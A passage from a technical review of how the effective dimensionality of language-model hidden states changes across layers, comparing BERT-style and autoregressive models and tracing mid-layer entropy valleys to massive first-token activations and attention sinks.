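| *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* | last tokens of question prompts | multiple-choice questions | mid-network peak in feed-forward updates; smoother in hidden states |
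| *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* | about 1,800 tokens from many passages | encyclopedia | peak at 40 to 60% of depth |
| Wang and colleagues | 5,000 tokens from many texts | held-out training-type text | peak at 56 to 58% of depth |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | 1,024 tokens of one text | the Pile | peak in early to middle layers |
| Ma and colleagues | generated tokens of one answer | the model's own reasoning | decline with depth |
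| Zhang and colleagues | generated tokens of many answers | the model's own reasoning | dip in the middle layers |

The rise, peak and decline recur across models with 12 to 48 layers, with and without mixtures of experts, and with several neighbour-based estimators, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one model family or estimator. It is less general across types of measure, as Skean and colleagues found that matrix entropy, a linear measure, drops in the middle layers of autoregressive models.

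The peak heights in different studies are not comparable, because they were measured on point clouds that differ in content, number of points and neighbour scale. The peaks are about 40 for last tokens, 20 and 15 for pooled tokens, and 10 within a text. Results at the last layer also vary. The dimension falls steadily towards the output in Wang and colleagues' models but rises again just before it in Cheng and colleagues'. In multiple-choice prompts, the last layer's dimension depends on the number of worked examples.

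Measurements of trained models can't show why the peak exists. The controls show that it requires learned weights and, for last tokens, coherent text. But all these language models combine a causal mask with next-token training, so the measurements can't separate the effects of the two. They also don't show that a model needs the peak to work well, because none of them involves changing the dimension and observing the effect. The estimates themselves may follow the spread of variance more closely than any true dimension.

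The peak in dimensionality starts about ten layers later in OPT-6.7B than in the other four models that Cheng and colleagues measured. OPT is the only one of the five that adds position information to the token vectors at the input, which could explain the delay. But GPT-2 XL does this too, and its peak comes at 42% of its depth, although in a different kind of point cloud. The five models also differ in training data, activation functions and details of attention, any of which could delay the peak.

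## Measurements that compare bidirectional and autoregressive models

Several groups have measured both kinds of language model with the same method, nearly all of them using linear measures. Several independently found that the linear dimension collapses in the middle layers of GPT-2 and Pythia but changes little with depth in BERT. Autoregressive models instead show a mid-layer peak when measured with neighbour-based estimators. The linear contrast between BERT and the two autoregressive models is large, but it does not extend to every autoregressive model, and it depends on which hidden states are included in the measurement.

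### Cosine similarity and share of variance

Early comparisons measured anisotropy, the concentration of hidden states along one or a few directions. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh compared BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo, using the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words. A high average means that the vectors of unrelated words point in similar directions. In 2021, Cai, Huang and colleagues agreed in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* that most vectors lie within a narrow cone, but they also found that the vectors form separate clusters. They argued that the space is isotropic within these clusters, meaning that the vectors are spread evenly in all directions.

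Average cosine similarity reveals little about effective dimension. Suppose we scale $n$ vectors to length 1 and call their mean $m$. The average cosine over all pairs is then

$$\frac{n\lVert m \rVert^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

For large $n$, the average cosine is almost exactly the squared length of the mean. It depends on how far the centre of the cloud is from the origin, not on the cloud's shape around that centre. A round cloud far from the origin has an average cosine near 1. A cloud stretched along a line through the origin, with equally many points on either side, has an average cosine near 0, although its participation ratio is 1.

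This may explain an early disagreement about GPT-2. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) measured the isotropy of word vectors after sorting them into clusters and subtracting each cluster's mean. BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic, but GPT-2 was still far from it, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. The paper suggests that the results differ because the measures do, since both Ethayarajh and Cai and colleagues relied on cosine similarity. If so, most of the unevenness in BERT lies between clusters of words, while GPT-2 has further unevenness inside them.

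In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) measured anisotropy by centring the representations and dividing their largest variance along any direction by their total variance. This ratio relates to dimension because it is the reciprocal of the stable rank. If the anisotropy is $a$, the participation ratio lies between $1/a$ and $1/a^2$, so an anisotropy of 0.9 means a participation ratio between 1.1 and 1.2.

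They applied it to token vectors from English Wikipedia, in batches of at least 4,096. The bidirectional models were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a relative of BERT. The autoregressive ones were GPT-2, GPT-J, Falcon, Llama 2 and versions of OPT with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Anisotropy stayed fairly even with depth in the bidirectional models. In all the autoregressive models it was highest in the middle layers, which gave a bell-shaped curve. High anisotropy means low stable rank, so this bell is a mid-layer valley in linear dimension. (ALBERT reuses one set of weights at every layer, which may by itself keep its curve even.)

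The bell-shaped anisotropy profile developed during training. In Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, anisotropy grew and then levelled off. Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that the TwoNN dimension, averaged over all layers, rose sharply early in training and declined later in six autoregressive models. Cheng and colleagues' results for Pythia-6.9B show that the late decline is not universal. Since Razzhigaev and colleagues followed only autoregressive models through training, their results can't show whether BERT goes through the same stages.

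### The entropy valley

Skean and colleagues found a similar valley using matrix entropy. They ran BERT-base, Pythia-410M and Mamba-370M on WikiText and computed prompt entropy, which measures how widely the token representations of one text are spread. Mamba is autoregressive, but it replaces attention with a running summary of the text that it updates with each token. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, while Pythia's dropped sharply in the middle layers.

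In a caption, Skean and colleagues group Mamba with Pythia as models whose middle layers change a lot, and contrast both with BERT. In the main text, they call Mamba's curves flatter and more uniform than Pythia's, and place it between Pythia and BERT. Both descriptions fit a shallow dip in the middle layers, so Mamba is weak evidence that every autoregressive model compresses strongly there.

Their explanation for the contrast is that BERT processes the whole text at once and so doesn't have to discard much information, while training on next-token prediction leads Pythia to filter out details. The comparison doesn't test this, and some of the gap could come from model size. Pythia-410M is nearly four times the size of BERT-base, and in the same paper larger Pythia models, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, had deeper valleys. Matrix entropy is also computed from uncentred hidden states,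 so a shared offset or a single very long vector can lower it.

The valley formed gradually over the training of Pythia-410M, as prompt entropy fell steadily in the middle layers and changed little in the earliest layers after the start. The neighbour-based dimension moved in the opposite direction, growing over the training of Pythia-6.9B. Repeating tokens in the text sharply lowered entropy in the middle layers, while replacing tokens with random ones raised entropy, mostly in the first few layers. The second result agrees with Viswanathan and colleagues, who found that scrambling a text raises its within-prompt dimension.

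Curvature and invariance scores also changed markedly in Pythia's middle layers and less in BERT. Curvature is the average angle between consecutive steps from one token's vector to the next. Invariance scores measure whether two slightly misspelt copies of a prompt get similar vectors. Neither estimates dimension, but these results make it less likely that the contrast between the models is specific to entropy.

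Skean and colleagues also looked at five image models. AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, had a mid-layer entropy valley like Pythia's. The other four, which learn from labels, masked patches or altered copies of an image, became steadily more invariant with depth. Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training causes the valley regardless of the type of data. This is suggestive, but AIM is the only autoregressive model of the five, so some other difference between it and the rest could be responsible.

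### Sixteen models and two patterns

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) has the widest comparison. Li and Subramani ran English sentences through each model and kept one vector per noun, verb or adjective, taken from the word's last token. They counted the principal components needed to reach a given share of the variance in the first, middle and last layers. The table shows ten of their sixteen models.

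| Model | Kind | Ambient dimension | Components for 50% (first → middle → last) | Components for 90% (first → middle → last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | bidirectional | 768 | 123 → 100 → 88 | 461 → 451 → 446 |
| BERT-large | bidirectional | 1,024 | 138 → 105 → 85 | 567 → 527 → 554 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | bidirectional | 1,024 | 196 → 133 → 29 | 688 → 635 → 423 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | autoregressive | 4,096 | 373 → 240 → 35 | 1722 → 2051 → 1119 |
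| OLMo-2-7B | autoregressive | 4,096 | 404 → 310 → 41 | 1772 → 2279 → 1550 |
| Gemma-2-2B | autoregressive | 2,304 | 216 → 8 → 11 | 1129 → 794 → 611 |
| GPT-2 small | autoregressive | 768 | 37 → 1 → 1 | 402 → 1 → 3 |
| GPT-2 XL | autoregressive | 1,600 | 113 → 1 → 118 | 838 → 1 → 914 |
| Pythia-6.9B | autoregressive | 4,096 | 391 → 1 → 96 | 1952 → 1 → 1925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | autoregressive | 1,536 | 184 → 1 → 9 | 835 → 1 → 452 |

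In GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, a single direction holds at least 90% of the variance in the middle layer, so the participation ratio there is at most 1.23. Li and Subramani found no such collapse in Llama, OLMo-2 or Gemma and group these models with BERT and DeBERTa on this measure. A mid-layer collapse is therefore common in autoregressive models but not universal.

The grouping partly depends on the threshold. Gemma's count declines gradually at 90%, but at 50% it drops from 216 to 8 by the middle layer. Llama and OLMo-2 also compress unevenly, since their counts at 90% rise in the middle layers before falling. Li and Subramani describe the collapsed models as expanding again in the final layers. Pythia and GPT-2 XL do, but GPT-2 small hardly does.

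The two families of measure also give very different results for Pythia-6.9B. Cheng and colleagues found that its neighbour-based dimension peaks in the middle of the network, where Li and Subramani count one component. These results are compatible because a few extreme points can create one direction of enormous variance without changing the distances between most points and their nearest neighbours.

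The collapsed models also contain huge individual values, which reach about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama. A few vectors with such values are enough to put most of the variance in one direction. If 1% of the vectors have a value of 8,000 in one coordinate and the rest are near zero there, that coordinate has a variance of about 634,000. If the other 1,535 coordinates had a variance of 10 each, they would add only about 15,000, and one direction would hold 98% of the total.

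The split between the families could come from the first token of the text, where massive activations often occur. BERT, DeBERTa, Llama and Gemma put a special marker there, which never enters a cloud of word vectors because it isn't a word. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 add no marker by default, so an ordinary word comes first and can carry the extreme values into the cloud. This would explain the results for every family in the table except perhaps OLMo-2, but Li and Subramani did not test the idea.

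### Participation ratios on two-class tasks

Kowsher and colleagues measured the participation ratio at each layer in the bidirectional models DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT (base and large versions of both) and the autoregressive models MobileLLM and SmolLM. The texts came from MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and SST-2, where it is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. To compare networks of different depths, they rescaled every model's layer numbers to a range of 1 to 12.

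The participation ratio fell with depth in every model, and the bidirectional models had higher values at every layer. On MRPC, it fell 77% in DeBERTaV3-Large, from 8.73 to 1.98, and 73% in MobileLLM-600M, from 5.38 to 1.44. DeBERTa's ratio was 62% higher at the start and 38% higher at the end, so the main difference is that DeBERTa started higher.

These figures probably describe fine-tuned models. Kowsher and colleagues say they fine-tuned all their models with a method that updates only three rows of each weight matrix, then extracted the hidden states for their mutual-information estimates. Where they report the effective dimensions, they do not say whether they also measured these after fine-tuning. The low final values are consistent with that, since a model trained to separate two classes tends to arrange its last layer along one direction.

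If so, the measurements describe the models after they learn a two-class task, and are much weaker evidence of what pretraining produces. They also cover few models. The best-matched pair is RoBERTa-base and MobileLLM-125M, which have the same number of parameters. RoBERTa had the higher participation ratio and the higher entropy at every layer. But RoBERTa has 12 layers and an ambient dimension of 768, while MobileLLM has 30 layers and an ambient dimension of 576, so even this pair differs in more than attention direction.

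A later version of the paper, retitled *FlowNIB* (Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues, 2026), describes the advantage of bidirectional models mainly in terms of mutual information. According to its abstract, the layers of bidirectional models have higher mutual information than those of similar and even larger autoregressive models. The participation ratios quoted here come from the 2025 version.

### A ratio that changes sign

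Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared bidirectional and autoregressive models by dividing the last layer's participation ratio by the first layer's and taking the natural logarithm of the result. The value is negative if the dimension falls between the two layers and positive if it rises. Yadav calls this quantity "total compression", which is confusing because a positive value means expansion.

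The log-ratio ran from -2.78 to -0.53 in eight bidirectional models and from 0.35 to 2.56 in 15 autoregressive models. Yadav attributes the difference in sign to the training objective. On this account, bidirectional models learn to sort inputs into a few classes and compress their representations towards the boundaries between them, while autoregressive models must choose among tens of thousands of tokens and therefore expand their representations.

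This explanation fits the fine-tuning better than the pretraining. In pretraining, BERT and RoBERTa learn to choose among the tokens of a large vocabulary, as GPT-2 does. Yadav later trained all eight bidirectional models to classify text by fine-tuning them on SST-2. Yadav did not fine-tune the 15 autoregressive models, but ran 2,000 news items through each and kept the last token's vector.

Fine-tuning on a few classes lowers the last layer's participation ratio. As a model learns to separate $K$ classes, its last-layer vectors gather around $K$ points. If the clusters are equally large and equally far apart, they span $K-1$ directions, so the participation ratio tends towards $K-1$. This limit is 1 for the two classes of SST-2, and the ratio fell to 1.27 in ELECTRA-base, a bidirectional model trained to detect replaced tokens. In a small six-layer network for forecasting time series, Kowsher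 and colleagues found that the dimension fell across the layers when the output had far fewer numbers than the input and rose when it had far more.

The first layer matters as much as the last. Its participation ratio equals the last-layer value divided by the exponential of the log-ratio, as in the following examples.

| Model | Kind | First layer | Last layer | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
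| RoBERTa-base | bidirectional, fine-tuned | 23.6 | 1.47 | -2.78 |
| BERT-base | bidirectional, fine-tuned | 8.8 | 1.69 | -1.65 |
| BERT-tiny | bidirectional, fine-tuned | 8.2 | 4.43 | -0.62 |
| DistilBERT | bidirectional, fine-tuned | 3.4 | 2.00 | -0.53 |
| GPT-2 XL | autoregressive | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 small | autoregressive | 2.7 | 7.8 | 1.05 |
| Phi-2 | autoregressive | 2.2 | 28.4 | 2.54 |
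| OPT-125M | autoregressive | 3.1 | 40.7 | 2.56 |

All 15 autoregressive models start with an effective dimensionality between 2.1 and 4.1, probably because the vectors are taken from the last token. News items tend to end in the same few tokens, such as a full stop, so their last-token vectors are still very similar after one layer. An effective dimensionality that starts this low has little room to fall, so the log-ratio will almost inevitably be positive.

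Yadav's results on a second task show that the sign of the log-ratio can change within a single kind of model. Fine-tuning on MNLI, which has three classes, gave log-ratios of +0.18, +0.28 and +0.19 for BERT-small, BERT-mini and BERT-tiny, compared with -1.75, -1.51 and -0.62 on SST-2. ELECTRA-small stayed negative, at -0.84. The sign changed for the BERTs mainly because of the first layer. BERT-small's implied first-layer participation ratio fell from 17.7 on SST-2 to 2.9 on MNLI, while the last layers of all three BERTs had only slightly higher participation ratios on MNLI.

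### The same models in different studies

Five of Yadav's models also appear in Li and Subramani's table, so we can compute the log-ratio of last-layer to first-layer dimensionality from both papers. Li and Subramani used versions that were not fine-tuned on a task, and they counted components instead of computing the participation ratio.

| Model | Yadav, participation ratio | Li and Subramani, 50% of variance | Li and Subramani, 90% of variance |
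|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | -1.65 | -0.33 | -0.03 |
| GPT-2 small | +1.05 | -3.61 | -4.90 |
| GPT-2 large | +1.38 | +1.38 | +0.22 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.35 | +0.04 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +1.40 | -3.02 | -0.61 |

BERT-base hardly compresses in Li and Subramani's data, which suggests that much of its compression in Yadav's data comes from fine-tuning. For GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the change in dimensionality has opposite signs in the two datasets. The two studies use different measures, but this can't explain the gap for GPT-2 small. In Li and Subramani's data, one direction holds at least 70% of the variance in GPT-2 small's last layer, so the participation ratio there can't exceed 2.04. In Yadav's data, it is 7.8.

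The choice of vectors may also determine whether there is a valley. Yadav notes that in the autoregressive models the participation ratio typically rises through the early layers and then levels off or falls near the end. These models include GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, but in Li and Subramani's cloud, both collapse in the middle layers. Yadav's cloud contains only the last token of each news item, so it leaves out the first token, where extreme values often occur. The two results are consistent if a few unusual tokens cause the valley, but hard to reconcile if the whole cloud collapses.

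In Kowsher and colleagues' figures, the log-ratio for MobileLLM-600M, an autoregressive model, is -1.32, which is well inside the range that Yadav found for bidirectional models. The log-ratio for DeBERTaV3-Large, a bidirectional model, is -1.48. If both models were fine-tuned, as seems likely, then they compressed their representations to nearly the same degree after the same treatment. The change of sign that Yadav found is therefore poor evidence of a difference between the two kinds of model.

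### What differs besides the kind of model

Fine-tuning and the choice of vectors account for the most misleading results, but the models also differ in several other ways:

- **Size.** Yadav's bidirectional models have 4 to 125 million parameters, and the autoregressive ones about 125 million to 3 billion, so the two ranges barely touch.
- **Training data.** Li and Subramani estimate about 13 billion tokens for BERT and 8 billion for GPT-2, but 300 billion for Pythia-6.9B, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. BERT dates from 2018, and many of the autoregressive models are five or more years younger.
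- **Normalisation.** Rescaling after every addition, as in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, limits how much longer one token's vector can grow than another's. The autoregressive models in Li and Subramani's table mostly lack this limit. ModernBERT lacks it too, which makes it a useful test case, but of these studies only Kowsher and colleagues' included it.
- **Tokenisation.** In Li and Subramani's data, BERT splits 7% of words into several tokens, Pythia 39% and GPT-2 42%. The same text therefore gives a larger within-prompt cloud in Pythia than in BERT, and larger clouds tend to have higher entropy. This would narrow the gap that Skean and colleagues found.
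- **Pretraining task.** DeBERTaV3 and ELECTRA learn to detect replaced tokens, so the bidirectional group mixes two quite different objectives.

BERT-base and GPT-2 small are the closest match among these models. They have the same number of layers and the same ambient dimension, similar parameter counts and amounts of training data, and they were released only months apart. They also show one of the largest contrasts. At the 90% threshold, Li and Subramani count 451 components in the middle of BERT and one in the middle of GPT-2. Size and data can't explain this gap, so the remaining candidates are the direction of attention, the training task, the order of normalisation and the missing opening marker. Matched training runs can separate the effects of some of these.

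None of these studies ran a neighbour-based estimator layer by layer on both kinds of language model. The closest is Valeriani and colleagues' comparison of a bidirectional protein model with an autoregressive image model, but the data differed too. These studies therefore don't show whether BERT's intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers, as Llama's does.

| Study | Models compared | Measure | Cloud | Direction of difference |
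|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* | BERT, RoBERTa; GPT-2 | isotropy after removing cluster means | word vectors | GPT-2 much less isotropic |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT; GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT, Llama 2, Falcon | share of variance in the largest direction, centred | tokens from Wikipedia | mid-layer anisotropy higher in autoregressive models |
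| Skean and colleagues | BERT-base; Pythia-410M, Mamba-370M | matrix entropy, uncentred | tokens of one prompt | deep mid-layer valley in Pythia, flatter in Mamba, none in BERT |
| Li and Subramani | 3 bidirectional; 13 autoregressive | components for 50%, 70% and 90% of variance | one vector per word | collapse in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5; Llama and OLMo-2 closer to BERT |
| Kowsher and colleagues | DeBERTaV3, ModernBERT; MobileLLM, SmolLM | participation ratio | texts from two-class tasks, probably after fine-tuning | higher in bidirectional models at every layer; falls with depth in both |
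| Yadav | 8 bidirectional, fine-tuned; 15 autoregressive, not fine-tuned | log-ratio of last to first participation ratio | film reviews; last tokens of news items | falls in bidirectional models, rises in autoregressive ones; probably due to fine-tuning and choice of vectors |

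## Experiments on what causes the differences between layers and models

Linear measures show a single dominant direction in the middle layers of Pythia-6.9B, while neighbour-based measures show dimension peaking there. Experiments published since 2025 explain most of this disagreement. In the middle layers of many autoregressive models, a few tokens, nearly always including the first, have hidden states with very large norms. These vectors can bring a linear estimate of dimension close to 1 even when the other hidden states are spread out. Other experiments change the training objective or the attention mask, which could in principle show why bidirectional and autoregressive models differ, but most of them measured task scores or similarity between layers rather than effective dimension.

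### How one long vector lowers the entropy

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes extreme values in a few coordinates of the first token's hidden state, and sometimes of the first full stop or newline. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that such values force the matrix entropy down. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's hidden state and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value of the uncentred table of hidden states then satisfies

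$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. (It is the average squared cosine of their angles to it, weighted by squared length.)

The proof takes two steps. The squared singular value $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest amount of squared length that the table has along any single direction, so every direction gives a lower bound. Along the first token's own direction, that token contributes all of $M$, and each other token contributes its squared length times the squared cosine of its angle. The total over all directions is $M+R$, so the top direction's share is at least $p = (M+\alpha R)/(M+R)$. The entropy is highest when the remaining share is spread evenly over the other $r-1$ directions, which gives

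$$H \le -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\ln(r-1)$$

provided that $p$ is at least $1/r$.

For a text of 100 tokens with $M = 1{,}000R$ and $\alpha$ near 0, $p$ is 1000/1001 and the three terms are about 0.0010, 0.0069 and 0.0046. The entropy is at most 0.0125 nats, compared with a maximum of 4.6 for 100 tokens, and the effective rank is at most 1.01. The bound is the same whether the other 99 tokens lie along one line or fill 99 directions equally.

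In this example, the first token is about 315 times as long as a typical other token. The effect depends on the length of the text as well, because more tokens make $R$ larger. If all the other tokens have equal lengths and $\alpha$ is 0, the effective rank can be at most:

| First token's length, relative to the others | 100 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 19.7 | 745 |
| 100 times | 1.11 | 2.6 |
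| 1,000 times | 1.001 | 1.02 |

Centring the table barely reduces the first token's contribution, because subtracting the mean removes only a fraction $M/N$ of it, or 1% for 100 tokens. This is why Razzhigaev and colleagues still found high anisotropy in the middle layers of autoregressive models after centring their data.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the bound with the measured entropy of Pythia-410M on 100 texts. The bound was loose in the early layers but nearly matched the measured values in the middle layers. The length of the first token's vector alone was enough to produce this match because the alignment term was small.

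### Removing the long vector

They also ran 7,500 school-level mathematics problems through six autoregressive models: two sizes of Pythia, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. Wherever the length of the first token's vector jumped, the entropy dropped. The changes in the two from one layer to the next had a correlation of -0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models. Because the correlation is between changes rather than levels, it mainly shows that the jump and the drop happen at the same layer. In Pythia-410M, both happened at layer 5 for every input. Llama 3 8B fitted the pattern poorly because its first token's vector was already very long in almost every layer, so its length changed little.

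One experiment tested causation in Llama 3 8B by setting to zero what the first layer's feed-forward part adds to the opening token, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The opening token's vector then stayed within about twice the length of the others, instead of growing to at least a hundred times their length. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared.

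The size of this recovery is unclear because the plots show normalised entropy (entropy divided by its maximum), but the text gives the same figures in bits. If the figures are normalised, a value of 0.4 to 0.5 for a 100-token text means an effective rank of 6 to 10, up from 1.1. If they are in bits, the effective rank only rises from 1.01 to about 1.4, and the cloud would be nearly one-dimensional even without the massive activation. The normalised reading is more plausible, because Li and Subramani needed 240 components to reach half the variance of word vectors in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B.

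Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B build their massive activations in several layers. Deleting the update in one of these layers only partly restored the entropy, but deleting it in all of them removed the valley. Gemma 7B develops the same imbalance differently. All its token representations start with large norms, and all but the first then shrink. This fits the theorem, in which only the ratio of $M$ to $R$ matters. In some models, the sinks remained after the entropy recovered, so a sink does not require a valley.

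In Pythia, the long first token, the sinks and the entropy drop were all present by training step 1,000. The previous snapshot was from step 1, so they could have appeared at any time in between. The test used only one prompt. Skean and colleagues saw Pythia-410M's valley deepen gradually over training, which is compatible with it starting early.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the valley as a stage of processing. They propose that early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it and late layers refine it into a prediction. The theorem gives a reason to doubt that middle layers compress information. If one vector determines the entropy, the entropy can't be used to tell whether the model has compressed the information in the other tokens.

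*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) offers some evidence that a skewed spectrum does not mean a smaller capacity. The transformers it tested were much more anisotropic than the state-space models, the family that includes Mamba. The experiment compressed one token's hidden state to $r$ numbers, reconstructed it, put it back into the network and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For a given $r$, the predictions changed by about the same amount in both kinds of model at every layer except the last, where the state-space models were much more sensitive.

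### How the first token becomes so long

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers create them, and a few layers near the end cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the feed-forward part of layer 7 creates them and layers 35 and 36 remove them. The residual connection carries them through the layers in between, whose updates to the affected coordinates are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The valley therefore covers most of the network. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that a single layer creates them, layer 7 in Qwen3-4B.

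The valley can also end because the other tokens' vectors grow longer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that models tend to lengthen these vectors in late layers more than they shorten the first token's, which reduces the ratio of the first token's length to the others' from over 1,000 to under 10. At a ratio of 10, the bound for a 100-token text already allows an effective rank of almost 20.

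The feed-forward part can produce such large values because in these models it multiplies two linear projections of its input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. Sun and colleagues argue that this happens when the input lines up with one particular direction. Their derivation assumes that the activation function passes its input through almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* and found that only one came close to meeting this assumption.

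They attribute the effect to one coordinate of the input. In Llama-3.2-1B, the first token's input had a value of 8.8 in coordinate 894 and values below 2 in size in all other coordinates. They then took random vectors, moved the largest value in each to a chosen coordinate, and fed them to this feed-forward part. The output spiked when the largest value was in coordinate 894, but not when it was in coordinate 0 or 1742. They also proved that as the value $x$ in such a coordinate grows, the output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector.

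On either account, the output has a fixed direction, which matters because the entropy theorem covers only the case of one long token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that $n$ long tokens could span up to $n$ dimensions. But in Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that the tokens with massive activations all point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities close to 1, so several long tokens would still produce one dominant direction.

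The token with massive activations is usually the first one because the causal mask lets that token attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. Sun and colleagues tested each token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models. Depending on the model, 98.4% to 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations in the first position, but they rarely did in later positions. This supports the explanation that ordinary first words put extreme values into Li and Subramani's word clouds for Qwen2.5, which adds no opening marker. The vectors of full stops and newlines can also become long, because early attention heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

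The order of normalisation also matters. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. Lower perplexity means lower prediction error.

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| before each part (standard) | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| before and after each part | 520 | 9.8 |
| after each part, and on attention's queries and keys | 92 | 10.0 |
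| bounded function applied to each coordinate | 153 | 10.0 |

Massive activations are therefore not necessary for good predictions. Sun and colleagues recorded perplexity, sinks and the largest activation, but not effective dimension. The theorem gives a rough estimate of the effect on it, assuming that the largest activation accounts for most of the first token's length, that $M$ is $1{,}000R$ in the standard model, and that the other tokens do not change. Normalising before and after each part then divides $M$ by 54, which leaves the first token with 95% of the total. The version with normalised queries and keys divides $M$ by about 1,700, which leaves it with 37%. Only the second change would probably remove the valley. OLMo-2 uses nearly the same design as that second version, which may be why Li and Subramani found no collapse in it.

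Sun and colleagues also nearly eliminated massive activations, with little effect on perplexity, by adding gates to attention that depend on the current hidden state. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested a different architectural change in models with 160 and 290 million parameters, reading the final prediction from a separate, protected part of the hidden state. Training rebuilt the first-token outlier inside this part, and pressure to keep the part sparse made the outlier larger. The title is too strong given the normalisation and gating results, but the experiment shows that the outlier comes back when it still serves a function in the model.

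### Why some studies find a peak and others a valley

Effective dimensionality dips in the middle layers when the set of representations includes a token vector with a very large norm and the measure weights directions by their variance. Studies in which either condition is missing find a peak instead.

| Study | Cloud | Contains first tokens | Measure | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | all tokens of one text | yes | matrix entropy, uncentred | valley |
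| Viswanathan and colleagues | all tokens of one text | yes | GRIDE | peak |
| Cheng and colleagues | last tokens of many texts | no | GRIDE | peak |
| Schulte and Rügamer | last tokens of many texts | no | matrix entropy, centred | peak |
| Li and Subramani (Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen2.5) | words from many texts | probably | components for a share of variance | valley |

Schulte and Rügamer's result is the most informative here. Like Skean and colleagues, they used a linear measure, and one of their models was Pythia-6.9B, in which Li and Subramani counted a single component. But Schulte and Rügamer included only last tokens, and the entropy rose and fell with depth much like the neighbour-based estimates.

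One very long vector barely changes neighbour-based measures. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the first token is so far away that it is not a near neighbour of any other token. Its distances to its own first and second neighbours are almost equal, so the logarithm of their ratio is close to zero. The maximum-likelihood form of TwoNN divides the number of points by the sum of these logarithms, so the long token raises the estimate by only about 0.1%. GPT-2 small can therefore have both a component count of one for word vectors and a TwoNN peak in the range of 19 to 22 that *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports for pooled tokens.

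Differences in centring probably matter less than the choice of point cloud and dimensionality measure, at least when a single token has an unusually large norm. They matter much more when all the tokens share an offset.

This explanation covers ordinary text but not every anomaly. Zhang and colleagues found a mid-layer dip in the last-token states that a model produced while reasoning. They used a neighbour-based estimator, which a few long vectors barely affect, so such vectors can't explain the dip.

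### Outliers in BERT and RoBERTa

BERT and RoBERTa also have abnormally large values, but in nearly all tokens. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) ran 10,000 sentences from each of two datasets through BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. In BERT-base, coordinate 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of the 3.68 million token vectors. In RoBERTa-base, coordinate 588 consistently had the highest. *BERT Busters* (2021) found abnormally large values in certain coordinates for up to 95% of tokens in encyclopedia text. The same coordinates had unusually large layer normalisation weights, which are the same for every token.

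The most extreme values are less evenly spread across tokens. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) found that over 97% of BERT's outliers were at full stops, commas and the sentence separator. They were strongest in the feed-forward output of the last layers, whereas massive activations in Llama and Qwen span the middle layers. The 95% and 97% figures are compatible if almost all tokens share a moderate offset, while punctuation and separators add a larger one. BERT's separator also acts as an attention sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the deeper layers direct much of their attention to it and to the opening marker, whatever the text.

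*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* distinguishes massive activations, which occur at only a few tokens, from "outlier features", which are large for most tokens. The distinction matters for dimension because centring the representations removes a constant offset but not a single long vector. GPT-2 has both. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that GPT-2 Medium has outliers in the same coordinates at every position, with the most extreme at the first token.

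BERT's offset can't be very large relative to the rest of the vector. Skean and colleagues used an uncentred measure, so a dominant offset would have lowered BERT's entropy, but it stayed high at every layer. A single dominant token is also unlikely, because BERT normalises each vector after every addition. Before the learned scaling, every hidden state in BERT-base has a squared length of exactly 768, so each token in a 100-token text contributes 1% of the total. The learned scaling can lengthen some tokens more than others, but only within limits, because it is the same for every token.

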